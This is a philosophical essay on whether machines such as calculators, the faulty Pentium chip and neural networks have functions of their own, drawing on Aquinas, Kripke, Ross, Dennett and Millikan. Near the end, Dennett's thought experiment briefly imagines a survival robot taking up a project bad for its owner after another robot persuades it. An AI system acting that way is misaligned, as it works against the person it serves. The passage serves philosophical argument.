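Aquinas explains that a mover's power shows in the movement of whatever it moves. An arrow flies straight at the target as though it could steer, because the archer aimed it. Clocks and other machines also move in an order that comes from reason, although they have no reason themselves. Aquinas says that natural things are related to God's art as artificial things are to human art. The hound's cleverness therefore belongs to God in roughly the way that the clock's accuracy belongs to the clockmaker.

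Aquinas also says that an animal's appetite is "determinate to one particular thing", whereas the human will is fixed only on good in general and can pursue one particular good or another. This is a reason for denying that a sheep chooses its grass. Ross uses "determinate" differently, to describe a thought with one exact content rather than an appetite that always goes the same way. Hilda can be thinking of addition, and not of any rival function, while remaining free to stop adding.

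The order in a movement doesn't show whether the reason behind it is in the moving thing or in something else, so Aquinas also considers whether all animals of one kind act in the same way. In the book of his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics* headed *The Principles of Natural Science*, he observes that every swallow builds the same nest and every spider the same web, but builders put up different houses because they judge the design and can vary it.

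This sign doesn't help much with arithmetic, because everyone who understands addition gives 125 for 68 + 57, and so does every working calculator. Variety is no better as evidence of reason, because a program with a random number generator can draw a new house every time without judging any of them. Aquinas's clock example is stronger, because we know that a clockmaker arranged its wheels. But having a maker can't by itself show that a thing lacks reason, since Aquinas thinks people have a maker too.

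### What a saw does by itself

Aquinas gives a fuller account of tools in the third part of the *Summa*, where he asks how a sacrament such as baptism, which uses ordinary water, can cause grace. He says a principal cause acts through its own form, or what it is in itself, and its effect resembles it, as when fire makes other things hot by its own heat. An instrument acts only through the motion that a principal cause gives it, and the effect resembles the principal cause. A couch, for example, resembles the design in the craftsman's mind, not the axe that shaped it.

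A tool has an action of its own. Suppose a carpenter is making a bench with a saw. The saw cuts because its teeth are hard and sharp, and it would cut in anyone's hands, but nothing about the teeth makes the result a bench rather than a ladder. The saw makes a bench only when the carpenter moves it along the lines that a bench requires. It makes the bench by cutting, not in a separate step afterwards, as Aquinas says of the axe and the couch.

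A carpenter's first few strokes might fit a bench and a ladder equally well, and her plan would settle which she was making. This looks like Ross's argument about machines, except that further strokes will produce one or the other, and anyone can tell a finished bench from a ladder.

A tool's form limits what anyone can do with it. Aquinas says in the commentary that a saw must be iron if it is to cut, but that iron doesn't turn into saws because it is hard. The saw's purpose explains why its material has to be hard, not the other way around. In a footnote to another of Aquinas's works, hosted at CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, the translator writes that "a looking-glass will not serve for a drinking-cup." Our logic gate was similarly limited, since we could use it for AND or OR but not for XOR.

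Aquinas describes the power that a tool gets from its user as passing and incomplete. A carpenter keeps her skill while she sleeps, and a saw hanging on the wall keeps its ability to cut, but the saw has the power to make a bench only while she is sawing with it. He compares this power to motion, which exists only while something is on its way somewhere.

Aquinas thinks that a sacrament, like an axe, helps to produce its effect. He rejects the view of some theologians that it works like a leaden coin for which the king has ordered his officials to pay a hundred pounds. Unlike a tool, the coin does nothing to bring about the payment and is only a sign of the king's command.

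### The calculator as a tool

By its own form, a calculator turns some patterns of voltage into others and lights up parts of a display. If it adds, it does so only as somebody's instrument. Those who credit its outputs to the designer's mind can now explain, as they couldn't before, how the circuit takes part in addition even if its physics doesn't determine which function it carries out.

Aquinas's account also suggests an answer to Ross's puppet. Neither the puppet nor the puppeteer walks, but a carpenter really does make a bench with a saw. Which comparison suits the calculator depends on what we mean by adding. If we mean producing a correct total, the calculator is like the saw, because the total on a bill, like a bench, exists apart from the person who made it. But Ross means an act of thinking. Understanding that 68 and 57 make 125 isn't a separate product, and no tool can do it for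 us. So Aquinas's account lets us say that people produce correct totals by means of calculators, but not that anyone has thereby thought that 68 + 57 is 125.

Aquinas's claim that the effect resembles the principal cause is harder to apply to a calculator. A carpenter has the bench in mind before she starts, but the person who keys in 68 + 57 doesn't know the answer, and the designer may never have thought of this sum. The circuit makes the display show 125 rather than 126, whereas the carpenter, not her saw, determines the shape of the bench.

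A closer comparison is a mitre box, a slotted wooden guide that holds a saw at 45 degrees. An apprentice who knows no geometry can cut an accurate corner with it, because whoever cut the slots got the angle right. The calculator's designer likewise understood addition and arranged the circuit so that each pair of numbers leads to its sum, and the user picks the pair. On this reading, the calculator's whole range of answers, including 125, resembles the design in her mind. The comparison doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who would still ask whether that design was addition.

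A calculator is like the leaden coin in one respect. Its circuit really produces the pattern on the display, as the saw works on the wood, but the pattern stands for a number because people have agreed to read it that way. In the same part of the *Summa*, Aquinas allows that a spoken sound, though only physical, has some power to make a listener understand, because it comes from a thought in the speaker's mind. The figure 125 also makes its reader understand something, but nobody had that thought first and then expressed it through the display. If the display has the same power as the voice, that power must come from the designer's general knowledge of addition.

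Writing about God and nature in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas says that one effect can come wholly from a principal cause and wholly from its instrument, in different ways. The carpenter and the saw, for example, both make the whole bench. In the same way, it can be true both that the machine produced the total on the bill and that a person produced it by means of the machine, so we don't have to divide the credit between them.

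But is that person the user or the designer? In another chapter of that work, Aquinas says that whoever applies a thing's power to some action is a cause of the action (*Selection from St. Thomas Aquinas*). A cook causes the cooking that fire does, even though the cook didn't make the fire hot. Similarly, we say that the carpenter made the bench, and we don't usually credit the toolmaker who made her saw. By this reasoning, the calculator's user is the principal cause, because she sets it to work on 68 and 57. That makes it harder to trace the 125 to the designer's mind.

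### Davison on machine learning

Andrew Davison, a theologian at Oxford, applies this account to machine learning and puts makers and users together in the primary position. An instrument, he says, by definition acts only because an agent moves it. Davison sets out six features of instruments from Aquinas and later Thomists, and uses their distinctions between forms of instrumental causation. Aquinas distinguishes, for example, a separate instrument, such as a stick, from a united one, such as the hand that moves the stick. A calculator is a separate instrument that we operate with a united one, the hand.

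Davison stresses that tools let us do things we couldn't do without them. In Christ Church, Oxford's *AI meets theology*, an interview about the paper, he says that for Aquinas, instruments "don't act; we act with them." But he adds that there is a sense in which the chisel produces the statue, even though it is truer to say that the sculptor carved it. Taken literally, these remarks conflict, since a thing that doesn't act can't produce a statue. Aquinas's two actions resolve the conflict, because the chisel cuts stone by its own action but can't carve a likeness without the sculptor.

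The account fits machine learning less well. Aquinas's craftsman has the couch in mind beforehand, but no engineer has in mind the connection strengths that a network will acquire in training. Even after training, Méloux and colleagues found thousands of rival explanations for a tiny network. Davison could reply that the craftsman needs to have in mind only the effect, not the tool's inner structure, just as a carpenter may know nothing about metallurgy. People who train a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s know exactly what result they want. The reply is weaker if a system produces something its makers hadn't thought of, such as a new proof, which resembles what they had in mind only in being a proof of the theorem they asked for.

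Davison's *Machine Learning and Theological Traditions of Analogy* offers an alternative to Ross's "simulated addition" as a way to describe the machine's own contribution. Theologians have long discussed how a word such as "wise" can apply both to God and to creatures, and Davison thinks their work can help with the less extreme case of people and their computers. In the interview, he says that "remember" and "solve" mean something similar, but not exactly the same, when applied to a computer and to us. He contrasts this with mere ambiguity, as in the bark of a tree and the bark of a dog.

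Aquinas's stock example of such a word is "healthy". A diet is healthy because it makes people healthy, not because it is in good health. If "adds" works like that, a calculator adds because of its relation to people who add. This fits the maker claim well, but analogy alone doesn't establish it. Someone who thinks calculators add in their own right can also say that their adding is similar to ours.

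In *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), Holtgrave reaches a similar view of tools by following the philosopher Martin Heidegger rather than Aquinas. He argues that when people say artificial intelligence now does what humans used to do, humans are mostly still doing the same things by different means. He attributes our readiness to see AI as an agent to a lack of practical knowledge. This lack may well explain why we talk about machines as we do. Someone who had never seen a calculator might suspect that there was a mind inside it, but would probably stop thinking so after using one for a week. But the explanation doesn't show that such talk is mistaken, because ignorance can also lead people to deny that something is an agent, as some have done with animals.

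### The bed, the wood and the divine art

Aquinas relies on Aristotle's account of nature to explain why a clock is only a tool and a hound isn't. Aristotle says in the *Physics* that natural things have within themselves a principle of motion and rest. For example, animals grow and heavy things fall. A bed or a coat has an innate impulse to change only because of its material. Aquinas's example is a knife, which falls when dropped because it is iron, not because it is a knife.

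The early Greek thinker Antiphon argued that if we buried a bed and the rotting wood sprouted, wood would come up, not a bed. He concluded that the material is what a thing really is and that every form is a passing condition of it. Aristotle accepts this for beds, whose form comes from art, but not for living things. Men come from men, so the form of a man belongs to his nature. Aquinas's followers say that a living thing has a substantial form, which makes it the kind of thing it is, while a maker gives an artefact only an accidental form, which rearranges something that already exists. Fourie draws on the same contrast in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025), which treats advanced AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from outside.

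But Aquinas also compares all of nature to the products of an art. If the clock's order belongs to the clockmaker, then the hound's order and ours would seem to belong to God, and Hilda would be as much a mere instrument as her calculator. Aquinas says that all things below God are like his instruments.

Feser avoids the difficulty by rejecting the comparison. In a passage quoted by Simon Gaine, a Dominican theologian, he says that natural objects aren't a kind of artefact, and so God isn't related to them as an artificer. He is opposing the kind of argument associated with William Paley, which treats organisms as if they were machines with purposes imposed from outside. Gaine replies in *God is an Artificer* that Aquinas did call God an artificer, and called natural things, in a certain way, God's artefacts. A carpenter applies an axe to cutting and may not have made the axe, but God gives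 things their forms and keeps them in existence. So God, unlike human makers, can make something with a substantial form and an end of its own.

*Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas* describes how Aquinas reconciles the claim that natures work towards definite ends through principles inside them with the claim that things without knowledge need direction from outside. In his view, God directs natural things through the inner principles he gives them. In the commentary, Aquinas calls nature a kind of divine art impressed on things, as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the means to move themselves into the form of a ship.

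Aquinas also distinguishes two senses of "instrument". In the strict sense, an instrument gets no principle of its own motion from whatever moves it, as a saw gets none from the carpenter. In the looser sense, an instrument is anything that moves one thing and is moved by another, even if it also moves itself. The human mind is an instrument of God only in the looser sense, so it can still be free. The hound also has an inner principle of action, and Aquinas quotes with approval the view that animals act willingly, though not from choice. So having an inner principle shows only that a thing is more than a tool. To show that people also reason and choose, Aquinas has to appeal to what is special about the human intellect and will.

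This reply is consistent, but it weakens the maker claim. If God can give creatures ends that are really their own, then a thing can get an end from a maker and still have it as its own. A defender who says that engineers gave the calculator its purpose therefore also has to show that they didn't, or couldn't, make that purpose part of its nature.

The reply depends on there being substantial forms. An "inner" principle must be one that belongs to a thing because of what the thing is, not just one located inside it, since a clock's spring is inside the clock. A materialist will say that a hound is also an arrangement of materials, only a far more intricate one, and that its heart pumps for the same sort of reason that the clock's hands turn. Antiphon's test doesn't refute her. A buried calculator won't produce calculators, but a computer program can copy itself, so in a sense programs do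 come from programs. Feser could say that the copy is only a pattern of voltages, which counts as a program because people treat it as one. But that returns to the dispute about circuits, and the test would no longer be an independent reason for his view.

### When the maker is dead

A calculator may work perfectly decades after its designer died. If an instrument acts and keeps its borrowed power only while something moves it, in what sense does the designer still move the calculator?

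We can say that the user moves a pocket calculator by pressing its keys. But a clock strikes the hour in an empty house, and a computer can total the day's sales at midnight with nobody there. Even Aquinas's arrow raises this problem, because it would still hit the target if the archer died as soon as it left the bow.

Aquinas's account of falling bodies suggests another answer. A stone's heaviness is a principle of its falling, but he says that the mover is whatever produced the stone and gave it the form from which the falling follows. That cause may no longer exist. Perhaps the designer still moves the calculator in this way, by having given it the form from which its behaviour follows. But in a clock driven by a falling lead weight, the motion comes from the nature of the lead, which the clockmaker didn't give it. He only arranged the wheels so that the weight's fall would turn the hands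 at a steady rate. Similarly, a calculator's battery and silicon supply the motion, and the designer supplied the arrangement that takes 68 and 57 to 125.

This is enough for the passage about the arrow and the clock, where Aquinas says that the movements of things without reason show an order of reason, but not for his account of instruments. The saw loses its power to make a bench once the carpenter puts it down, while the clock keeps its order in storage. So the two passages seem to describe different relations. The designer is related to the calculator as the clockmaker is to the clock, and the user more as the carpenter is to the saw.

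Aquinas holds that God causes the powers of creatures for as long as those powers last, and that every operation would stop if he ceased. This is his reply to the objection that a maker who gives things their powers at the beginning has nothing more to do when they act. No engineer sustains a calculator in this way, so the comparison between human and divine art can't show that a dead designer is still at work.

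We can still give the designer some credit for the total. If a poacher sets a snare and dies that evening, it is natural to say that he caught the hare found in it the next morning, though he never had that particular hare in mind. The designer likewise meant her device to give correct sums but never thought of this one. On this view, she helped produce the midnight total. But she is dead, so she isn't thinking about it, and no arrangement she left behind can make it true that she is adding now. Anyone who says she added through the machine must mean only that she brought about a correct total.

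### Can machines shape themselves?

Aquinas's image of the timbers assumes that no real shipbuilder can give wood the means to form itself into a ship. Modern engineers seem to have come closer when they train a neural network. A procedure makes small changes to the strengths of the network's connections to reduce its errors on a set of examples, and repeats this until the network can tell a 0 from a 1. The network takes a useful form without anyone setting each connection by hand.

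Aquinas points out that someone can act for an end without deliberating when the means are already settled. A good harpist doesn't deliberate about each chord, and someone writing doesn't stop to consider how to shape the letters. Aquinas uses this to defend the claim that nature acts for ends, so he can't consistently reject the comparison with machines such as the network on the ground that they never deliberate.

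Aquinas has a better reason for rejecting it in his discussion of a doctor who cures himself. The cause of the cure is inside the patient, but only because he happens to be a doctor. The art of medicine and the illness can exist in different people, and usually do. In a natural body, by contrast, Aquinas thinks the principle of motion can't be separated from the thing that moves. Training looks like the doctor's case. The procedure that adjusts the connections is separate from the network. Engineers can apply it to a different network, and they often switch it off when training ends. Even if both run on one computer, the network is more like a patient who shares a body with his doctor than like timber that grows into a ship.

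Some devices are harder to divide in this way. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room warms, because one metal expands more than the other, and the bending switches off the heating. The strip is both the sensor and part of the control. It bends by its own nature, as the knife falls because it is iron. But if an electrician reverses the connections, the same bending will turn the heating on when the room is already hot. So the strip naturally tends to bend, but it keeps the room at 20 degrees only because of how the electrician wired it.

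We can apply the same test to the network. If we swap the labels on the training examples, it will learn to call every 0 a 1 as readily as it would have learned the correct answers. An acorn, by contrast, grows into an oak or not at all, and Aquinas argues that seeds show a natural end because a given seed doesn't produce just anything. The test isn't conclusive, because a child will learn French in one family and Japanese in another, and we don't infer that she has no nature of her own. We would want to find in the machine something like the child's need to understand the people around her, which explains why she learns a language at all.

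Aquinas's image does not rule out people making something with ends of its own. He notes that art and nature can both produce health, and that a doctor heals by heating and cooling, as nature does. Biologists have put laboratory-made genomes into bacteria, which then feed and divide like other bacteria. An Aristotelian could object that the biologists only rearranged living material that already had a nature. But the bacteria are partly a product of design, and they still seek food for themselves, not for the biologists. If a machine had ends of that sort, the fact that engineers built it would not be a good reason to call those ends imposed.

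## What could fix a machine's function: makers, users or history

The wiring of an 8-bit adder doesn't determine whether the 44 it gives for 200 + 100 is a wrong sum or a correct remainder. If there is a fact about which it is, something else must determine it, and the obvious candidates are the adder's designers and users. Some philosophers look instead to causes, evolution or the structure of the world, which could settle the matter even if nobody had any intentions about it.

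Philosophers often discuss these candidates in terms of original and derived intentionality. Something has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, and derived intentionality if it gets its meaning from something else, as the figures on a calculator's display do. Daniel Dennett, who rejects the distinction, introduces it with an encyclopedia, whose articles are about thousands of things only because people write and read them. If we load the text into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may think that someone is replying, but the answers still seem to get their meaning from us. A chess program's goals, such as winning and hiding its plans, may also seem to be really ours. Dennett remarks that such examples persuade people without amounting to an argument. He is right, because the examples are all of simple machines and don't show that a more complicated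 one would be the same.

### The designer's intention

The simplest reason for calling the calculator's 125 a sum is that its designer meant it to add. Kripke objects that we then have to ask what the designer meant by "add". The difficulty begins with his admission, quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that he never told himself to answer 125 to 68 + 57. He intended to apply the same rule as before, but he had given himself only finitely many examples of it. The designer is in the same position if she tested her circuit on a few thousand sums and never thought about 68 + 57.

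She could reply that she worked from a definition and not from examples. A reader of Feser's blog suggests Peano's axioms for arithmetic, which define addition with two equations. If S(n) is the next number after n, the equations are:

- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

To add 2 and 2, we write the second 2 as S(S(0)). The second equation, used twice, turns 2 + S(S(0)) into S(S(2 + 0)), and the first turns that into S(S(2)), which is 4. The same procedure gets from 68 + 57 to 125 in 57 steps, with no exception for large numbers. Another reader answers by imagining "Schmeano's axioms". The sceptic can ask what the designer meant by S. If she meant an operation that gives the next number until some enormous limit and 5 after that, the same two equations define a function like quus. The sceptic can ask the same question about the words in any further definition she offers.

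This programmer regress ends with the designer if human thought is determinate, as Ross believes. If it isn't, she can't give the machine a more definite function than the one she has in mind, but that function may still be definite enough for most purposes. For example, if her idea of addition leaves open only sums too long for anyone to write down, there is still a fact about what her calculator should show for 68 + 57. The regress is a more serious problem for the claim that she gave the machine a pure function, because a pure function has to settle every case.

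Even if the designer's intention settles a machine's function, the function may not belong to the machine. Feser considers the proposal that God, as the programmer of the human brain, determines which program it runs. He rejects it because the meanings of our thoughts would then be in God and not in us, just as the meaning of a written sentence is in the people who use it and not in the ink. By the same reasoning, a calculator that adds because an engineer meant it to add has no function of its own.

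### Simulated addition or derived addition

Ross holds that the machine merely simulates addition. A defender of derived meaning can reply that it really adds, because people have made its signals stand for numbers. Which view is right depends on whether the designer's intention can rule out every function incompatible with addition. If it can, the machine adds, and Ross is wrong to say that this is impossible in principle. If it can't, the machine doesn't add, and the designer gives it only a purpose and the word "adding".

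Whether an agreement among people can turn one activity into another depends on the activity. A chess program castles when it moves its king two squares towards a rook and puts the rook on the king's other side, because the rules people have adopted require nothing more. But if everyone agreed to call a puppet's movements walking, the puppet still wouldn't walk. The defender of derived meaning thinks adding is like castling, so once people have agreed which signals stand for 68, 57 and 125, a process that reliably leads from the first two to the third is addition. Ross thinks adding is a form of understanding, and giving a machine's signals a meaning doesn't make the machine understand them.

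Ross's argument about quus doesn't decide between these views, because it concerns only what the physical process can rule out by itself. The derived account is closer to ordinary speech and explains why a shop can rely on the calculator's total, but it does so by using "add" for something that requires no understanding. Someone who uses Ross's argument to show that human thought is immaterial, and also says that calculators add by derived meaning, is therefore using "add" in two senses. So the calculator's derived addition is no evidence that the designer's thinking took place in it.

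### The Pentium division fault

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993, and it got some divisions wrong. In November 1994 Tim Coe, a chip designer, reported an example. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should give 4,195,835 again. The Pentium gave 4,195,579, which is too small by 256, or about one part in 16,000. The correct quotient begins 1.33382, so the chip must have calculated about 1.33374.

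Coe made a mistake of his own when he reported this. Winter (1994), in *Glaring FDIV bug in Pentium!*, pointed out that Coe had typed the wrong number for the multiplication, so his formula should have given about 5,596,491. Winter could tell it was a slip because he could see what Coe was trying to do. Does anything similar make the chip's answer a mistake?

*Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the Pentium's division fault to a table in the chip's circuitry. The author recovered the table's contents by examining the transistors under a microscope. The Pentium divided one digit at a time, as we do in long division, but in base four and with digits from −2 to 2. Negative digits let it correct for an earlier digit that was slightly too high. In base ten, a circuit could reach 29 by choosing 3 for the tens and −1 for the units. The chip chose each digit by using the leading binary digits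 of the divisor and of the remainder so far to look up one of the table's 2,048 cells. Five cells that should have held 2 held 0, and the procedure can't recover from an error that large. Divisions rarely reached those cells, so only about one in nine billion random divisions went wrong.

We can define "quivision" as the function that gives, for any two numbers, the result a working Pentium with the original table would give. It matches division as the chip was meant to do it in nearly every case, but for Coe's numbers it gives about 1.33374. The chip performs quivision perfectly, since none of its parts had broken and the same two numbers always led to the same wrong answer. Quivision is therefore a real counterpart of quus, except that people ran cases in which it differed from the function they wanted.

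For Kripke, whether this was a malfunction depends on which program Intel's designers stipulated. Intel said that a script left out a few entries when it transferred the table to the circuit. If so, the chip departed from the designers' table. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects this explanation because 16 entries were missing (11 of them with no effect), in a pattern that fits a mathematical mistake in defining the table. In that case, the chip matched the designers' table, and the mistake was in their program.

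I think the chip divided badly on either account. Someone who wants to go to the station may turn left on purpose because she believes the station is on the left. If it is on the right, she has still taken a wrong turn. The designers likewise chose their table in order to divide, so that aim takes priority over what they put in any particular cell. Their correction supports this. Intel could have changed only the five bad cells, but it also put 2 in every unused cell, which removed about a third of the terms in the circuit. The designers cared about getting the right quotients and were free to choose any table that produced them.

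Even a correct Pentium doesn't give exact quotients, because it keeps only a limited number of digits. In his introduction to an article by Coe, *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Andrew Schulman tries the same division on a cheap pocket calculator. It gives 1.3338204, and multiplying back produces 4,195,834.8, which is 0.2 too low. He doesn't call this a fault. Physically, the calculator's 0.2 and the flawed Pentium's 256 are both differences from the exact answer, but we call the first rounding and the second an error because of what people expect from each device. The Pentium followed a published standard under which a quotient should be accurate to the last binary digit it keeps.

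So the chip divided badly by a standard that came from people. The sceptic can still ask whether the designers meant division or quivision. But they treated the bad cells as a defect when they found them, and the company eventually spent $475 million replacing the chips. This evidence doesn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but it is better than we could have if the rival function differed from division only in cases nobody will ever reach.

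### The user's purpose

People can also give a machine a new function without changing anything inside it. Dennett's example is a vending machine's coin detector, which he calls a "two-bitser" after the American slang for a quarter. A quarter puts the detector into a state in which it accepts the coin. A worthless disc, or slug, sometimes puts it into the same state, and we say that it has made a mistake. Standard vending machines also can't tell quarters from some Panamanian quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same stock. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the same detector because it accepts quarter-balboas, then accepting one is correct, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake.

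Dennett adds that much depends on how the detector got there. If the company chose it for the job, the first quarter-balboa it accepts is already a correct detection. If it arrived by accident, that first acceptance means nothing until people notice that the detector is useful and start to rely on it. The detector would be the same inside in both cases.

Intel once changed the use of a chip in a similar way. Some early 386 processors made errors in 32-bit multiplication at particular temperatures and voltages. According to *Intel's $475 million error*, the company sold them for 16-bit software only and stamped this restriction on them. The chips were as unreliable at 32-bit multiplication as before, but these errors no longer counted as failing to do the job people bought them for.

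These examples fit Searle's view that computation is relative to an observer, but not every observer can decide what a machine computes. If a passer-by decides that an American vending machine detects quarter-balboas, the same coins still count as slugs. Anderson (2019), in *Information Processing Artifacts*, uses the philosopher Hughes's theory of artefacts to say whose purposes matter. On this theory, a type of device has a function only if using it in a certain way is a means to some goal in ordinary situations. Its capacity to serve that goal must also be valued by people who could actually use it for that purpose, not just by people who imagine such a use.

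On this account the faulty Pentium had the function of dividing, because using it was a good way to find quotients in ordinary situations. It failed in only about one case in nine billion. Anderson also doesn't require users to understand the circuit. He mentions physical systems that people can use for computing even though the systems' own creators can't explain their abilities.

Anderson separates a device's physical capacity from its function, and holds that a device computes only when somebody uses it. If a cat walks across a calculator's keys and enters 68 + 57, the display shows 125 as usual. The calculator has exercised its capacity, but on Anderson's account no computation has taken place. This seems strange, because the circuit does exactly what it does for a person. The best reply is that computing is like paying. Nobody has paid for anything when a coin rolls off a table onto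 a shop counter, even though the coin moves much as it would if a customer had slid it there.

If two people use the same adder for different purposes, it can have a different function for each of them. This is reasonable for tools, but it means that the function isn't the machine's own. The user's purpose also raises Kripke's question again, since we can ask what the user meant by "adding" just as we can ask what the designer meant.

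### One machine, many authors

Most computers have many designers. A computer scientist who commented on Feser's blog points out that different companies may design a chip's basic instructions, the operating system and the application. He asks, "So who owns the meaning?" and suggests that the answer may vary from layer to layer.

Suppose a hotel's computer totals a bill. The chip's designer included an instruction that adds numbers of a fixed length and goes back to zero when the total is too large. The application's programmer combines many of these instructions to add longer numbers, and the hotel's owner wants to know what a guest owes. We don't have to choose one of these people as the sole author of the total. The designer's intention settles whether an instruction has worked properly, and the programmer's settles whether the program has. If the owner enters last year's prices, the instruction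 and the program may both have worked perfectly even though the bill is wrong.

The Pentium shows why we need to say which layer of a machine we mean. When Intel defended the chip, it suggested that some users might need a software workaround. A program that detects the troublesome divisions and does them another way will give correct quotients on a faulty chip. The computer as a whole then divides correctly, even though its division instruction is still faulty.

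The members of one team may also have different things in mind. One engineer may know only the table, and another only the script that transfers it. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, gave another history of the fault, in which the engineers shrank an old table and relied on a faulty proof. *Intel's $475 million error* objects that the earlier chip he mentions had no such table. People who know the subject well therefore disagree about what the designers were doing with the table, but nobody doubts that they wanted the chip to divide. When a machine has many designers, then, it is safer to appeal to the purpose they shared than to what any of them thought about a detail. However, a shared purpose may be partly vague, and Ross would say that a vague purpose can't give a machine a pure function.

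### Surroundings and causes

A machine's surroundings might fix its function without relying on anybody's purpose, as Leftow suggested they might for the brain. Feser replies that Quine's linguist can see the surroundings too, and still can't settle what "gavagai" means. But Feser's reply doesn't defeat Leftow's suggestion, because Quine allowed the linguist only behavioural evidence, and the full physical surroundings include much more.

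The 8-bit adder is a better test of Leftow's suggestion. When the adder tracks a rotating platform with 256 steps to a turn, its output of 44 matches the platform's position. Suppose instead that it counts visitors to a museum, 200 in the morning and 100 in the afternoon. The output is 44, although 300 people came. The surroundings alone don't make the 44 right in the first case and wrong in the second, because the museum's 44 also matches something, namely the remainder when we divide the number of visitors by 256. To call it wrong, we have to assume that the adder was supposed to match the number of visitors, and the surroundings don't include that fact unless they include the people who installed it.

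Causal theories of meaning attempt to specify which connections matter. In a simple version, a symbol means "triangle" if triangles typically cause it. The philosopher John Haldane, whom Feser quotes, objects that this doesn't distinguish the concept of a triangle, a figure with three angles, from that of a trilateral, a figure with three sides. Every triangle is a trilateral and every trilateral is a triangle, so the same figures cause both symbols. Yet the concepts are different, and it takes some geometry to show that they always apply together. Haldane thinks there are indefinitely many ways to think about any natural object or property.

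A causal theorist can answer part of this by looking inside the machine. One sorting machine might count corners while another counts straight edges. Both would accept every triangular tile, but they would treat a bent wire with three straight parts differently, because it has only two corners. That difference is a physical reason to call one a corner counter and the other an edge counter. It doesn't fully answer Haldane, who can ask whether the first machine responds to corners or to places where two edges meet. Those are two ways of thinking about the same feature, so testing the machine on other objects won't distinguish them.

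Causal theories also have trouble explaining error. If slugs as well as quarters cause the two-bitser to accept a coin, its state seems to mean "quarter or slug", and it never makes a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a solution. Suppose someone mistakes a cow for a horse. Cows lead her to say "horse" only because horses do, but horses would lead her to say it even if cows didn't. So "horse" means horse, and applying it to the cow is an error. Dennett asks how Fodor can rule out that her word means "horse or animal that looks like one". Fodor's test is even less helpful for the coin detector, because quarters and slugs affect it through the same sensors, and neither effect depends on the other. We could say that it responds to slugs only because engineers tuned it to quarters, but then we are relying on the designer again.

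If a causal theory worked, a machine could have meanings of its own, since nobody would need to assign them. The theory suits machines with sensors better than it suits calculators. Quarters can push a lever in a coin-operated machine, but the number 68 doesn't cause anything. A person has to press the calculator's keys, and she has already decided which number they stand for.

### Natural functions

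David Lewis's distinction between natural and contrived functions may work better for numbers. On this view, a machine's function is the one that best combines being natural with fitting the machine's behaviour.

This works well for the Pentium. Quivision fits every answer the chip gives, but it is a strange function with scattered exceptions. Division fits almost as well and is far more natural, so we can say that the chip divides and occasionally makes a mistake, without mentioning what anyone at Intel intended. The result is less attractive for the 8-bit adder. Addition modulo 256 is a natural function and fits every output, so the adder would never overflow. If a shopkeeper used it to total a bill and got the wrong amount, her mistake would be choosing the wrong device. Naturalness doesn't help with the gate that can be read as AND or as OR, because neither function is more natural than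 the other.

A further objection is that naturalness doesn't explain why departing from a function should count as a mistake. Jupiter's pull bends a comet's path slightly away from an ellipse, a very natural curve, but nobody says the comet made a mistake. If we call the Pentium's answer an error but not the comet's deviation, the reason must be something other than naturalness. A defender could reply that naturalness only selects the function and that something else makes it a standard. That other source could be the machine's designer or, as Ruth Millikan would say, its history.

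### Selection

According to Millikan, a thing's function is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are more of them. Hearts pump blood and make a rhythmic sound, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping, so only pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, because the function comes from the history of hearts, not from what a particular heart can do. Millikan thus offers a standard for malfunction that doesn't depend on anyone's intention. Kripke said a machine's physics couldn't provide such a standard.

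Feser, following Buechner, objects that for any program natural selection might have given us, some other program would have had the same survival value. If addition helped our ancestors share out food, then quaddition, which matches addition except that it gives 5 for enormous numbers, would have helped them just as much. Someone who follows Millikan can answer that giving 5 for enormous numbers never helped anybody, so it can't be part of the explanation of why the ability was selected. That is a good reason not to say that selection gave us quaddition, but giving correct sums for enormous numbers never helped anybody either. Selection therefore seems to settle only the cases that made a difference to survival, or were like those that did. That is enough to fix a heart's function, but Ross would say that addition requires more.

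Millikan's idea also applies to machines. Manufacturers keep making calculators because earlier ones gave correct totals and people bought more of them. A new calculator would then have the function of giving correct totals, even if the original designer had been trying to make something else. People's role in the selection doesn't by itself show that this function is derived from them. Breeders selected sheepdogs for herding, but we don't conclude that the herding is the breeder's rather than the dog's.

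The comparison is limited because a sheepdog can be hungry or hurt, and its abilities matter to it, whereas nothing seems to be good or bad for a calculator. Selection could give the calculator a function that it can fail to perform without making success or failure matter to it. This view also implies that a calculator that came together by pure chance would have no function, although it would show 125 for 68 + 57 like any other. Basing functions on what a thing can do now would avoid this result, but it would take us back to the thing's present physical properties, from which we can't tell when it is making a mistake.

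### The survival robot

Dennett uses selection to argue that human meaning is no more original than a machine's. He asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can only do so by sleeping in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection until then. Someone may want to put a road through a fixed site, so you build a giant robot to carry you. It has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots that want the same supplies. Since you will be unconscious, it must make its own plans, and it will form smaller goals that you never thought of. It might take up a project that is bad for you, perhaps because another robot has persuaded it to.

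Someone who says that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say the same of the robot, however well it plans and talks about its plans. On that view, its real purpose is to preserve you. Dennett then cites the biologist Richard Dawkins, according to whom we are survival machines that evolution built to preserve our genes. We have acquired goals that don't serve our genes, just as the robot may acquire goals that don't serve you. If the robot's meanings are derived because of how it came to exist, ours are too.

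One reply is that the robot's designer has thoughts, which she could pass on to it, but genes have none. Dennett himself asks how our literal meanings could depend on the merely metaphorical aims of genes. He answers that natural selection, though it has no foresight, picks out designs for reasons, as when it favoured hearts because they pump blood. This may show that evolution explains why we have meaningful thoughts, but it doesn't show that our thoughts borrow their meaning, since there was no earlier meaning to borrow. A defender of original intentionality could therefore accept that evolution produced us and say that meaning began with creatures like us. She would then have to explain why it couldn't begin again in a robot.

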